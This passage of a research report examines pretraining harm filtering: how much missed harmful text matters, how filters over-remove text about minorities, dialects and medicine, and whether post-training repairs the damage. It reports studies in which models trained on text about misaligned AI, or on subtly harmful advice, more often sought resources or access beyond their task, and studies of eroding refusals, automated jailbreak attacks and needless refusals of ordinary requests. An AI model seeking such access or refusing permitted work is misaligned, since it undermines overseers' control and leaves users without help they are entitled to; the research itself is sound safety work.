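In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) provide the closest thing to a low-dose curve for language, though they used text that protects a disposition. They took a partly trained model with one billion parameters and trained it on a final 500 million tokens before post-training. One version received ordinary web text, and another received safety text made up of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts.

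After identical fine-tuning, both versions refused harmful requests about equally often. Further training for helpfulness then made both refuse less, but the version with safety text lost less of its refusal. Lu and colleagues call this difference protection. They reduced the dose by adding the same window to checkpoints that had already trained on more data:

- at about 1% of earlier training tokens, protection was 9.1 points
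- at 0.1%, it was 3.0 points, with a standard deviation across runs of 4.5
- at 0.0125%, it was about 0.5 points

They also kept the early checkpoint and shortened the window. Fifty million tokens, again about 0.1%, still had a clear effect, but five million, or 0.01%, had almost none. Five million tokens at the early checkpoint and 500 million at the latest one thus had similarly negligible effects. If count were what mattered, as it nearly is for backdoors, the larger amount should have done far more. (The later checkpoint may also have been harder to change for other reasons.)

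The safety text had to come last, because most of the protection disappeared when 500 million tokens of web text followed it. Content also mattered, since a window of text about how AI systems should behave, including discussion of alignment, had almost no overall effect. Timing might affect harmful text differently, and refusal is only one disposition, but the results agree with those of Tice and colleagues that timing is important.

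The most detailed series of measurements on harmful text comes from fine-tuning. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 answers to medical questions, replacing a varying share of the correct answers with subtly harmful ones. It then measured how often the model declined chances to gain resources or access beyond what its task required.

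With the model's step-by-step reasoning switched off, its rate of aligned answers was lower than that of a model fine-tuned only on correct advice. The drop was 5 points when 25% of the data was harmful, 15 at 50%, 30 at 75% and 43 at 100%. The drop at 25% is smaller than the 8 points the test could reliably detect. The effect is weak at low harmful shares and grows faster at higher ones, the reverse of the pattern for images. With reasoning switched on, no drop was detectable up to 75%, so testing only in that mode would have made the harmful data look almost harmless.

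### Whether the last few hundred documents matter

Nobody appears to have directly tested the effect of a few hundred ordinary misses, but the results for dispositions suggest it would be very small. Tice and colleagues added about 7.4 million negative documents throughout training, and the misaligned rate rose by 6 points. If the effect were proportional to the number of documents, 250 would raise the rate by 0.0002 points. Even if each of those 250 had a thousand times that effect, the rise would be 0.2 points, well below the test's uncertainty of 1 to 2 points.

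Lu and colleagues also found almost no effect from the smallest window they tested, five million tokens at the end of pretraining. That is about 4,000 web documents of average length, all on related subjects. Kaplan found no detectable change at harmful shares of 5% and 7.5% (300 and 450 examples), but he tested those shares only with reasoning on, which hides much of the effect.

For ordinary text, the share of harmful documents in each stage of training is a better guide than the number of misses. A filter that reduces hostile AI text from 1% of the corpus to 0.1% has probably done most of the good it can, and removing another few hundred documents would make no measurable difference. The same share may do much more damage in midtraining, so a lower threshold is easier to justify there, and it puts far less text at risk of wrongful removal.

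Measuring the missing part of the curve would be affordable. Tice and colleagues estimate that training one of their models from scratch costs about $35,000, and midtraining accounts for less than a tenth of its pretraining tokens. A developer could start from a shared checkpoint and vary the share of negative documents in midtraining from 0.001% to 1%, with several runs at each level, for about the price of training a few full models.

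## What a model loses when harmless text is removed

A lower threshold removes more harmless text, and the damage depends mostly on which text is removed. Removing harmless text reduces both volume (the total amount of training text) and coverage (the range of subjects, styles and communities in that text). Coverage is much harder to restore than volume, which developers can replace easily, and harm scorers tend to remove text in a way that reduces coverage.

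### Volume and coverage

Suppose a filter wrongly removes 10 million harmless documents from the billion-document corpus, and 50,000 of the corpus's documents are about treating poisoning. If the filter chose harmless documents at random, every subject would lose 1% of its documents, and 49,500 of those on treating poisoning would remain. But a real scorer gives higher harm scores to documents with words such as "toxin" and "lethal dose", so the filter might remove 90% of the documents on treating poisoning and leave 5,000, while still removing 10 million harmless documents in total.

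Losing a random 1% of the training tokens does almost no harm. Suppose the part of a model's prediction error that depends on data is inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of tokens, which roughly matches published scaling laws. The 1% loss then raises that part by only about 0.3%.

The concentrated removal is more serious. If 500 documents mention a particular antidote, about 50 remain after filtering. If a model needs 100 documents to learn a harmless fact, as an earlier example assumed for a hazardous one, 50 are too few for it to learn about the antidote. Adding ordinary web pages restores the token count but doesn't replace the lost documents about the antidote.

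A general benchmark would probably not detect the loss. If a test has 1,000 questions, five of them about poisoning, and the model's accuracy on those five falls from 80% to 40%, the overall score drops by only 0.2 points, while its standard error is about 1.4 points. On a test of 400 questions about poisoning, the same model's score would drop by 40 points, with a standard error of at most 2.5 points on each score. The drop of one or two points on MMLU caused by strict biology filtering is therefore weak evidence about specialised subjects such as virology.

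### Why the errors cluster

Scorers rely heavily on vocabulary. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways labelled examples can bias a classifier. Annotators who don't know African American English often mislabel it as toxic. Words such as "gay" and "Muslim" are also common in toxic examples because much abuse targets minorities, so a classifier learns to treat the words themselves as evidence of toxicity.

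Word lists also match harmless text. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) counted the matches for two lists in web text. The five most frequent matches for the list of hateful terms included "married to" and "of white". The top five for the list of sexual terms included "sex" and "nude", which also occur in medicine, education and art history.

Prompted language models do better but still wrongly flag many pages on some subjects. On the labelled web pages that Mendu and colleagues used, their GPT-4 Omni prompt had a precision of 0.89 for sexual content but only 0.59 for self-harm. The self-harm figure is imprecise because it corresponds to only 17 flags, about seven of them wrong. Such errors are likely on pages about suicide prevention and eating disorders.

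### The C4 word list

The best-documented early case is C4, the cleaned corpus derived from Common Crawl. One cleaning step removed every document containing any word on a blocklist originally compiled to keep offensive words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt C4 without this step and compared the two versions in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*.

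The blocklist cut the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million (about 8%) and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion (21%). The removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430, presumably because a longer document has more chances to contain a listed word.

Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law and politics. Documents that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than those that mentioned other identities. In a small sample the team read, most of the removed documents mentioning "lesbian" or "gay" were offensive or sexual, but 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither. These included discussions of same-sex marriage.

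The team also estimated each document's dialect with a model trained on tweets and US census data. The blocklist removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. The model's dialect labels are rough for web pages, but the differences are large.

African American English made up 0.07% of the remaining documents. If the estimates are right, the list removed about 185,000 documents in this dialect. These were only 0.05% of the whole corpus, but removing them cut the model's exposure to the dialect by nearly half.

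### What detoxified models lost

Dodge and colleagues expected models trained on such data to perform poorly on text by and about minorities, but did not train any models to test this. Xu and colleagues tested a related question on GPT-2, using four methods that reduce toxic output. None of the methods filters pretraining data; the closest one fine-tunes the model on non-toxic comments.

On non-toxic tweets, a method that steers the model's internal activity away from toxicity as it writes raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 for White-aligned English and 4.3 for tweets that mentioned minority identities. Stronger settings widened such gaps. With another method, an extreme setting raised perplexity on African American English from about three times that on White-aligned English to almost 400 times. Crowdworkers also found that detoxified models stayed on topic less well when a prompt was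 in African American English.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, came closer to testing a pretraining harm filter. They scored the documents in C4 with Perspective API, removed those above one of three thresholds, and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on each version. In the table, "toxic output" is the share of non-toxic prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations scored above 0.5. The other columns give the loss (average prediction error per token) on three kinds of text.

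| Threshold | Documents kept | Toxic output | Loss, least toxic web text | Loss, most toxic web text | Loss, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 44% | 2.30 | 2.62 | 2.87 |
| 0.2 | 85% | 28% | 2.33 | 3.16 | 2.93 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 20% | 2.32 | 3.28 | 2.97 |
| 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 2.47 | 3.52 | 3.14 |

Every model trained for the same number of steps, so the higher losses come from the change in the mix of text, not from a shorter training run. The model trained with the strictest filter predicted text about as well as a model less than a third its size (417 million parameters) trained on unfiltered text.

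Most of the removed text was probably harmless. Perspective API's scores estimate the probability that a text is toxic, and only about 0.6% of C4 documents score 0.5 or more. A threshold of 0.2 removed 15% of documents, about 25 times as many. Removing more text also had a shrinking effect on toxic output. Removing the first 15% of documents lowered it by 16 points, the next 28% by 8, and a further 35% by 3.

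Filtering raised the loss more for some groups than for others, which the averages don't show. Before filtering, the model had almost the same loss on Wikipedia sentences about female actors (3.414) and male actors (3.412), but filtering raised it more for the women. Among ethnic groups, text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering and the largest increase afterward. African American English started with a higher loss than White-aligned English (5.53 against 4.77), and filtering widened the gap.

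Even these comparisons may understate the damage, because loss can barely change while a model almost stops writing about a subject. Welbl and colleagues prove this for filters on a model's output. If the filter accepts every document with a probability of at least ε, the loss on a document of n tokens rises by at most

−ln(ε) / n per token

If a filter rejects 99% of outputs that mention female actors, such documents can become up to a hundred times rarer, yet the loss on a 500-token document rises by at most 4.6 / 500, or about 0.009 per token. Welbl and colleagues warn that filtering training data raises similar concerns. A large gap in loss is therefore good evidence of lost coverage, but coverage can also be lost when the gap is small.

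A biased toxicity scorer can also make a filter's threshold seem too high. After the strictest filtering, 30.2% of the model's outputs that Perspective API scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Human raters judged most of the high-scoring outputs from strongly detoxified models to be harmless. A developer who lowers the threshold until no outputs score as toxic may therefore remove harmless training text because the scorer mislabeled harmless outputs.

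### What newer audits found

Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven filters on five samples of Common Crawl from August 2024, each with about 103,000 documents. They identified named people in the text and looked up their gender and origin. The table gives the percentage of mentions that each filter removed. "Post-colonial" covers people from formerly colonised countries and certain minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

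| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual word list | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Hate word list | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Perspective API | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| FastText classifier | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| profanity-check classifier | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Quality filter modelled on Wikipedia | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
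| Quality filter modelled on popular web links | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

The harm filters removed few mentions overall, but profanity-check removed mentions of Western women about four times as often as those of Western men. Some of these removals were probably correct, since the most frequently removed occupation among Western women was pornographic actor, which was not one of their five most common occupations in the unfiltered text. The study covers only people notable enough to appear in Wikidata, a public database.

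Different classifiers flag different text. FastText flagged 2,649 sentences and profanity-check flagged 2,155, but profanity-check caught only 35.8% of the sentences that FastText flagged. Removing every sentence flagged by either classifier would remove about 3,860, or about 46% more than FastText alone. Combining classifiers to reduce misses can therefore also widen the range of harmless text that a model loses.

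A June 2026 audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* by Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, compared four pretraining filters with three guardrails, which are models that check what users type into a deployed system and what it produces. The main dataset contained 72,659 Common Crawl sentences that at least one of the filters had flagged. The table gives the percentage of sentences flagged in selected groups.

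| Sentences that mention | Sexual word list | Hate word list | Dolma classifier | Llama Guard | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 48.5 | 5.7 | 23.0 | 21.5 | 33.0 | 43.6 |
| Transgender people | 76.8 | 3.5 | 20.5 | 38.1 | 48.1 | 68.3 |
| Men | 47.3 | 6.0 | 23.5 | 19.4 | 31.3 | 42.1 |
| Women | 61.4 | 6.0 | 25.5 | 30.1 | 43.3 | 56.5 |
| Central America | 99.3 | 0.2 | 8.1 | 95.9 | 65.9 | 98.7 |
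| Western Europe | 46.4 | 15.1 | 29.0 | 6.5 | 26.9 | 37.9 |

The last three columns are guardrails. The fourth filter, a classifier called HateBERT, flagged less than 1% of sentences in every group.

The sexual word list and all three guardrails flagged sentences mentioning transgender people more often than those mentioning cisgender people, and sentences mentioning women more often than those mentioning men. The hate list flagged sentences mentioning transgender people less often, because it contains few relevant terms. The figures for Central America are so high that many of those sentences may come from similar pages, perhaps sexual advertising. If so, the flags could be correct.

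The dataset includes only sentences that a filter had flagged, so these percentages, including the word list's 76.8% for transgender people, do not show how much of all web text about a group a filter would remove. The rates also seem inconsistent. If every sentence was flagged by at least one of the four filters, their rates should add up to at least 100% for each group, but for men they add up to only 77%. The direction of the differences is more credible than their exact size.

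Stranisci and colleagues measured agreement between systems with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The sexual word list scored about 0.50 with both MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, and 0.25 with Llama Guard. The other three filters agreed only weakly with any guardrail. A model trained on text filtered with the sexual word list might therefore know less about certain groups, and a guardrail might then block much of what it can still write about them.

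Two linguistics students also reviewed 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that the filters flagged. One was a description of how to examine a wart, which the Dolma classifier had flagged. The 88.5% can't serve as an estimate of over-removal, because the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed. The students were also weighing the cost of removal against the cost of keeping a sentence, which is a different question from whether it is toxic. (Their own agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.46.)

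A filter can remove too much text about a group and still miss abuse of that group. All four filters let through 2,948 sentences that MD-Judge classified as toxic or harmful to a group's representation.

### Whether larger models need less filtering

Quality filters remove far more text than most harm filters, so evidence about them is relevant to how much over-removal matters, though it may not settle the question. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* compared a random sample of Common Crawl, about 670 million tokens, with five filtered versions of it. The mildest filter removed documents with too few common English words and kept 50.4% of the tokens. The strictest was the quality pipeline mentioned earlier, which kept 2.1%. The experiment varied model size and training length to find the lowest loss possible with each dataset.

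Small models did better when trained on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better when trained on the unfiltered sample than on any filtered version. Large models could even benefit from documents whose words had been shuffled, apparently because a shuffled document still shows which words occur together.

Models trained on unfiltered text need a lot of compute to outperform those trained on filtered text. A model with a billion parameters needed about one pass over the 670-million-token sample to overtake its counterpart trained on a standard filtered version, but about ten passes over a sample of 10 billion tokens. For a pool of 240 trillion tokens, the paper predicts that filtering would stop helping at about 10^30 arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times its estimate for the largest current pretraining runs. This prediction extrapolates across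 a 24,000-fold increase in pool size.

For harm filters, this result bears only on over-removal. If large models can use even shuffled text, they can surely use the clinical and legal pages that a harm filter removes by mistake. A trial with a small model might show no loss from removing these pages, because a small model could not have made much use of them anyway. Lost volume will also become harder to replace as developers run short of new text and train on the same documents repeatedly.

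The conclusion that no filter is best does not apply to harm filters. The experiments measured prediction and performance on simple benchmarks, without post-training, and did not measure whether the models became more dangerous. Large models can learn from little or poor text, and this may also be true of hazardous text. Developers would need harm filters just as much without quality filters. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that a quality filter modelled on Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences and about 90% of those that harm filters had flagged.

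*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* also identifies text that could hurt models of any size, such as many documents claiming that Copenhagen is the capital of France. It includes a simple model of when removing such text helps. Let p be the share of relevant training text that supports the right answer, weighted by its similarity to the question. Let k_right and k_wrong be the shares of supporting and contradicting text that the filter keeps. The improvement in the model's log loss on that question is

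improvement = −ln(p + (1 − p) × k_wrong / k_right)

Suppose 95% of the relevant text is accurate. A filter that keeps 90% of the accurate text and 10% of the inaccurate text lowers the loss by about 0.05. But if technical vocabulary causes the filter to keep only 5% of the accurate text and the same 10% of the inaccurate text, it raises the loss by about 0.05. The model becomes less accurate because the filter removes 95% of the accurate text but only 90% of the inaccurate text.

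In a check of four academic subjects, documents that supported the right answer outnumbered those that contradicted it by more than ten to one, so filtering could improve little there. The formula also leaves out part of the harm from lost coverage, because it depends only on the ratio of right to wrong text. A filter that removed 99% of both would appear to do no damage, even if too few documents remained to teach the subject.

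## Whether models that saw less harmful text handle it worse

Some researchers argue that even correctly removing harmful documents has a drawback, which this report has not counted so far. They think a model needs some experience of harmful text to recognise it, refuse to produce it, or discuss it sensibly. A model that was never trained on racist abuse may not recognise it in a user's message, and may learn less from later safety training.

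If they are right, missing a harmful document does less harm than it seems. If a missed document makes the model more harmful by h but improves its handling of such text by g, in the same units, the net harm is h − g. A larger g justifies a higher threshold, and if g exceeds h, removing harmful text makes the model worse even when the filter makes no errors. The value of g is probably highest for the first examples of a kind of harm and falls with each additional one, so the best filter might leave some harmful text in.

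### Toxicity filters and toxicity detection

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, tested how toxicity filters affect a model's ability to detect toxicity. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on C4 (without its word-list filter) and on the Pile, another public corpus, after removing documents that Perspective API scored above one of five thresholds. For one model, they instead removed the least toxic documents. They then fine-tuned each model on labelled examples and tested whether it could tell toxic text from harmless text.

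The table shows most of the results for C4. Higher detection scores are better. The last column gives the average change in three measures of toxic output, relative to the unfiltered model.

| Filter | Data kept | Social Bias Frames | ToxiGen | DynaHate, round 3 | DynaHate, round 4 | Toxic output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic text removed | 92.2% | 93.2 | 91.4 | 90.0 | 85.7 | +15.6% |
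| None | 100% | 91.2 | 91.1 | 89.0 | 84.2 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 97.7% | 90.7 | 91.3 | 87.7 | 83.4 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 85.8% | 90.5 | 90.5 | 86.1 | 82.8 | −23.8% |
| 0.5 | 75.8% | 89.8 | 90.5 | 86.9 | 81.9 | −35.0% |
| 0.3 | 60.8% | 89.4 | 90.2 | 82.1 | 75.6 | −52.1% |

The strictest filter halved toxic output but lowered detection by 7 and 9 points on the two rounds of DynaHate, a dataset of examples that people wrote to fool classifiers. Fine-tuning on labelled examples did not close that gap. The same filter lowered detection by less than two points on the other two tests.

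Most of the smaller differences are hard to distinguish from noise. In another experiment in the same paper, a model trained on all of C4 scored 93.1 on Social Bias Frames, 1.9 points above the unfiltered model in the table, and 87.4 on round 3 of DynaHate, 1.6 points below it. Longpre and colleagues recommend removing the least toxic text for models meant to detect toxicity, but doing so raised scores by at most two points on any test.

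The drop on DynaHate evidently depends on the kind of text removed, not just the amount. A quality filter that kept only 45.6% of C4 improved average detection by 1.8%, while the strictest toxicity filter kept 60.8% and lowered it by 5.2%.

But this is weak evidence that removing harmful text makes a model worse at detecting it. The strictest filter removed 39% of the data, whereas Mendu and colleagues classified at most 4.1% of the pages in their web corpora as toxic. If the toxic share was similar here, about nine tenths of what the filter removed was harmless. The model may have lost its ability to detect subtle hate because it was trained on too few harmless texts that resemble hate, such as texts that argue about it or quote it. At the 0.95 threshold, where the filter removed only 2.3% of the data, detection fell by an average of 0.7%, which is within the noise.

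The loss also matters more when the main model itself has to moderate a forum or advise a victim of harassment. A developer can train a separate moderation classifier on the documents the filter removed and use it to check users' messages, but that doesn't help the main model with these tasks.

### Toxic text and later detoxification

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, added toxic text instead of removing it. They trained one-billion-parameter models on about 20 billion tokens of C4, plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They kept the amount of C4 text fixed and varied the 4chan share from 0% to 25% in steps of five points, training two models at each share.

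Their hypothesis concerns how a model stores concepts. A network can represent a concept as a direction in its internal activity, but it has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept j:

entanglement of i = max over j ≠ i of |v_i · v_j|

Here v_i and v_j are directions of length 1. The value is 0 if a concept's direction is perpendicular to all the others and 1 if it is the same as another or its exact opposite. In a toy network that had to fit 12 features into four dimensions, a rare feature became less entangled as its share of the training data grew. If toxicity is rare in the data, its direction may overlap with those of unrelated concepts, and suppressing toxicity would then damage those concepts too.

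Results from the larger models give this some support. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier for each of a model's 384 attention heads (components that relate tokens to one another) to detect toxic text from the head's activity. Average accuracy was about one percentage point higher for models trained with 25% 4chan text than for those trained with none, and more heads reached high accuracy.

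They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic, including steering, which shifts the activity of the 30 most informative heads away from toxicity while the model writes. The table compares models trained on data with no 4chan text and data with 10% 4chan text. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100 on replies to prompts from two test sets, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts (RTP). Loss is the prediction error on ordinary web text, so a rise means the model got worse in general.

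| Method | ToxiGen, 0% | ToxiGen, 10% | RTP, 0% | RTP, 10% | Loss, 0% | Loss, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
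| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

The model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the other model without any treatment, but less toxic with each treatment. The DPO result is the most relevant to developers, because DPO is a common part of post-training and the two models' losses barely differ. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the models were within about two points of each other.

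The benefit is exaggerated in the rows for stronger steering, because the same strength did more general damage to the model trained on 4chan text. It is fairer to compare medium steering of that model with strong steering of the other, since their losses are similar (2.85 and 2.88). In that comparison, the model trained on 4chan text is far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RTP (14.3 against 13.3).

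Li and colleagues also ran an automated attack that searches for prompts to elicit harmful answers. With strong steering, it succeeded on 38.5% of 200 prompts for the 10% model and 46% for the clean one, a difference of only about one and a half standard errors. Without steering, the attack succeeded at least 80% of the time on both.

More toxic text did not always help. With steering, toxicity was lowest at a 4chan share of 10% and rose again beyond it. With DPO, 10% and 15% gave similar results and 20% was worse. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the right share by experiment and do not recommend a share near 25%.

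A real filter changes the corpus differently than this experiment did. The experiment's smallest share of 4chan text, 5%, is already above the toxic share that Mendu and colleagues found in web corpora, so it didn't test the lower shares where most filters operate. The 4chan posts also come from one forum with a recognisable style, and a model may find them easier to isolate and suppress than scattered abuse from thousands of sites. The results give a reason to test whether g is large, but they don't show that cutting toxic text from 3% of a corpus to 0.3% makes the final model worse.

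### Filtering alone, rewriting and refusals

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared filtering with ways of reusing the removed text. They scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5, taking the higher of two scorers' ratings to keep misses low, and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of the data. All the models had the same post-training, which included examples of refusals. Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, so the team then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems and measured how often harmful requests succeeded.

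| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All text, unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only text scored 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten versions of text scored 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues based on text scored 4 or 5 | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons based on those dialogues | 23.0% |

(For the last row, the paper gives 23.0% in a chart and 20.0% in its text.)

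Filtering alone made the model five points worse, which Maini and colleagues attribute to its never having encountered unsafe patterns. That difference is not large compared with the likely sampling error. If the test contained 500 requests, the standard error of the difference would be about three points, and variation between training runs would add to the uncertainty.

The experiment also measures how long refusals last once a model has learned them. Before the mathematics fine-tuning, harmful requests succeeded 1.6% of the time for the model trained on unfiltered text and 0.7% for the one trained on the full set of additions. A developer who tested only at that stage would see almost no difference. The gap after fine-tuning matters most for open-weight models, which users can fine-tune themselves.

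The improvement from rewriting may mean that models need text about abuse, but it doesn't show that they need harmful text. The rewritten versions discuss the same subjects in a different way. In one, a web page with a postcard of a lynching becomes a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. Keeping only text scored 0 probably removed a lot of writing about abuse, including history, journalism and medical advice. That over-removal could explain the damage, as with the strictest filter in the experiment by Longpre and colleagues.

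Lu and colleagues compared a model trained on their safety text, in which critiques accompany examples of harm, with one trained on ordinary web text instead. Later helpfulness training lowered refusals of the 200 unsafe prompts in XSTest, a test of refusals, by 35.7 points in the first model and 51.2 points in the second. On AdvBench, a set of harmful prompts, refusals fell by 7.2 and 11.8 points. A single pass over the 219 million distinct tokens of safety text worked nearly as well as repeating them to fill 500 million.

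General text about AI behaviour had almost no protective effect in that study, so specific examples of harm seem to help when a critique accompanies them. A missed document adds harmful text without critique or rewriting, and such text seems to help less. In the experiment by Maini and colleagues, the model trained on unfiltered text resisted harmful requests only slightly better than the one trained on filtered text, and less well than the one trained with rewritten text.

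### Refusing questions about a removed subject

Rathi and Radford found that filtering can make refusals easier to teach. They took their 1.8-billion-parameter models, from which they had filtered medical text, and trained them to chat. They then fine-tuned each model to answer consumer health questions with a one-sentence refusal and ordinary instructions with a normal reply. On new questions, averaged over three fine-tuning runs, the results depended on the kind of filter:

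- The model trained with a placeholder in place of each medical token refused health questions at twice the rate of the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests.
- The model that read medical tokens as context, without learning to predict them, refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model and also handled ordinary requests normally.
- The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

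Only one method therefore doubled the refusal rate, and most pretraining harm filters use a different one, removing whole documents. The poor result for document filtering may be partly due to how the models were trained to refuse. When Rathi and Radford trained them to output a single special token instead of a sentence, the document-filtered model rarely refused ordinary requests, though it still refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model.

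They also tested recognition directly, using a linear classifier to separate medical tokens from others based on a model's internal activity. The classifier did almost as well on the filtered models as on the unfiltered one, and the gap shrank as the models grew. But in models of 61 million parameters, token filtering made it much harder to separate text on neurology from text on infectious disease.

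This limits how precisely a developer can control refusals. Suppose a developer wants a model to refuse questions about making a virus more dangerous but answer questions about vaccines. If the filter has removed most text on both, the model may treat the two subjects alike, and training it to refuse one could make it refuse the other. A lower threshold would cause this problem in more subjects, so over-removal could lead to unnecessary refusals as well as gaps in knowledge.

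A filtered model that doesn't refuse may also answer badly. One token-filtered model gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as the usual causes of botulism in adults. Across the health questions, token filtering cut the correctness of answers by a factor of 10 to 20. Developers want useless answers to questions about how to make a toxin, but such answers could be dangerous for someone who has been poisoned and needs help.

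### Two explanations

O'Brien and colleagues attribute the conflicting results to differences in what the filters target. In their view, a model needs exposure to harmful text to control a disposition such as toxicity, but it can be safe without precise hazardous knowledge because it can't reveal information it never learned.

Rathi and Radford focus instead on how hard the harmful text is to recognise. After token filtering, medical words are unfamiliar to the model, so refusal training only has to teach it to tell familiar text from unfamiliar. Toxic text is harder to recognise because it mostly uses words that also occur in harmless text, so the model has to judge how they combine.

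Both explanations fit the main results, because medicine is a body of knowledge and has its own vocabulary, while toxicity is a disposition and mostly uses ordinary words. The difference between the two kinds of token filtering favours Rathi and Radford's explanation. Both kinds removed most of the model's medical ability, but refusals doubled only when the placeholder kept the words out of training, which a distinction between knowledge and dispositions doesn't predict.

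A better test would use targets that separate the two factors. The table lists the effect that filtering would have on later refusal training under each explanation.

| Text removed | If the type of target matters | If familiarity matters |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge in everyday words, such as how to talk someone out of their savings | Little or no harm | Refusals become less accurate |
| A disposition with its own vocabulary, such as extremist slang | Refusals become less accurate | Little or no harm |

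For each target, a developer would train paired models with and without the filter, give both the same refusal training, and then count how often each refuses harmful requests and harmless requests that use similar words.

Another test could avoid training new models by using those that Rathi and Radford have already trained. One of their health questions asks how to tell a cold from Covid, and the token-filtered models replied about low temperatures. The word "cold" was familiar to them, but not as the name of an illness. If familiarity matters, these models should refuse questions with familiar words like "cold" less often than questions with rare medical terms like "botulism".

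Neither test would show whether models need harmful text or only harmless text about harm. That would require comparing three models: one trained on everything, one trained without the pages that careful labelling identifies as harmful, and one trained without an equal amount of harmless text on the same subjects. If only the third handled harmful requests worse, the decline would come from wrongly removing harmless text, and correctly removing harmful text would be as beneficial as it first appeared.

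### Larger models

The experiments on toxicity, rewriting and medical refusals used models with at most 1.8 billion parameters, and no one appears to have published a direct replication on larger ones. Size could change the result in either direction. Larger models learn more from each example, so the harmful text that a filter misses might be enough to teach them to recognise harm. But *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* found, for quality filters, that larger models also get more out of text that looks worthless, so they might lose more when a harm filter removes text.

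*Alignment Pretraining* provides the closest evidence at a larger size, from 6.9-billion-parameter models. Removing most text about AI from a corpus that also contained positive examples of AI behavior made little difference to alignment after post-training, and adding documents about misaligned AI sometimes improved it. If models need bad examples to control a disposition, filtering should have made alignment somewhat worse. The positive examples may have prevented this, since many of them also describe the harmful action that the AI rejects.

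## Which error later training can repair

A filtering error does less harm if later training can undo its effect. Post-training can correct much of the effect of missed documents on a model's dispositions, but it tends to hide hazardous knowledge without removing it. A developer can put wrongly removed text back into training, but has to notice what is missing and separate the harmless documents from the harmful ones.

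### Missed text that shapes a disposition

Tice and colleagues gave all their models the same post-training. They fine-tuned each one on 2.15 million conversations, more than 100,000 of them about safety, and then used DPO on over 250,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers on the article scenarios after this training, under each of three opening instructions.

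| Pretraining data | No role given | "AI assistant" | "Helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 34.9 | 41.0 | 33.5 |
| Filtered | 30.8 | 31.4 | 27.7 |
| Unfiltered, negative documents throughout | 26.9 | 26.8 | 20.9 |
| Unfiltered, negative documents in midtraining only | 44.6 | 46.8 | 42.3 |
| Unfiltered, negative documents in final stage only | 45.7 | 47.5 | 42.6 |
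| Unfiltered, positive documents throughout | 13.2 | 12.4 | 9.3 |
| Unfiltered, positive documents in midtraining only | 24.2 | 20.2 | 13.8 |
| Unfiltered, positive documents in final stage only | 15.2 | 14.4 | 9.4 |

Before post-training, the filtered model's rate of misaligned answers was 14 percentage points lower than the unfiltered model's. Afterwards it was 4 to 10 points lower, depending on the instruction. Post-training therefore repaired only part of the misalignment that filtering would have prevented.

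The same is true of negative documents added late. Adding them in midtraining had raised the rate by 22 points, and adding them in the final stage had raised it by 29. After post-training, the rates of these two models were still 6 to 11 points above the unfiltered model's.

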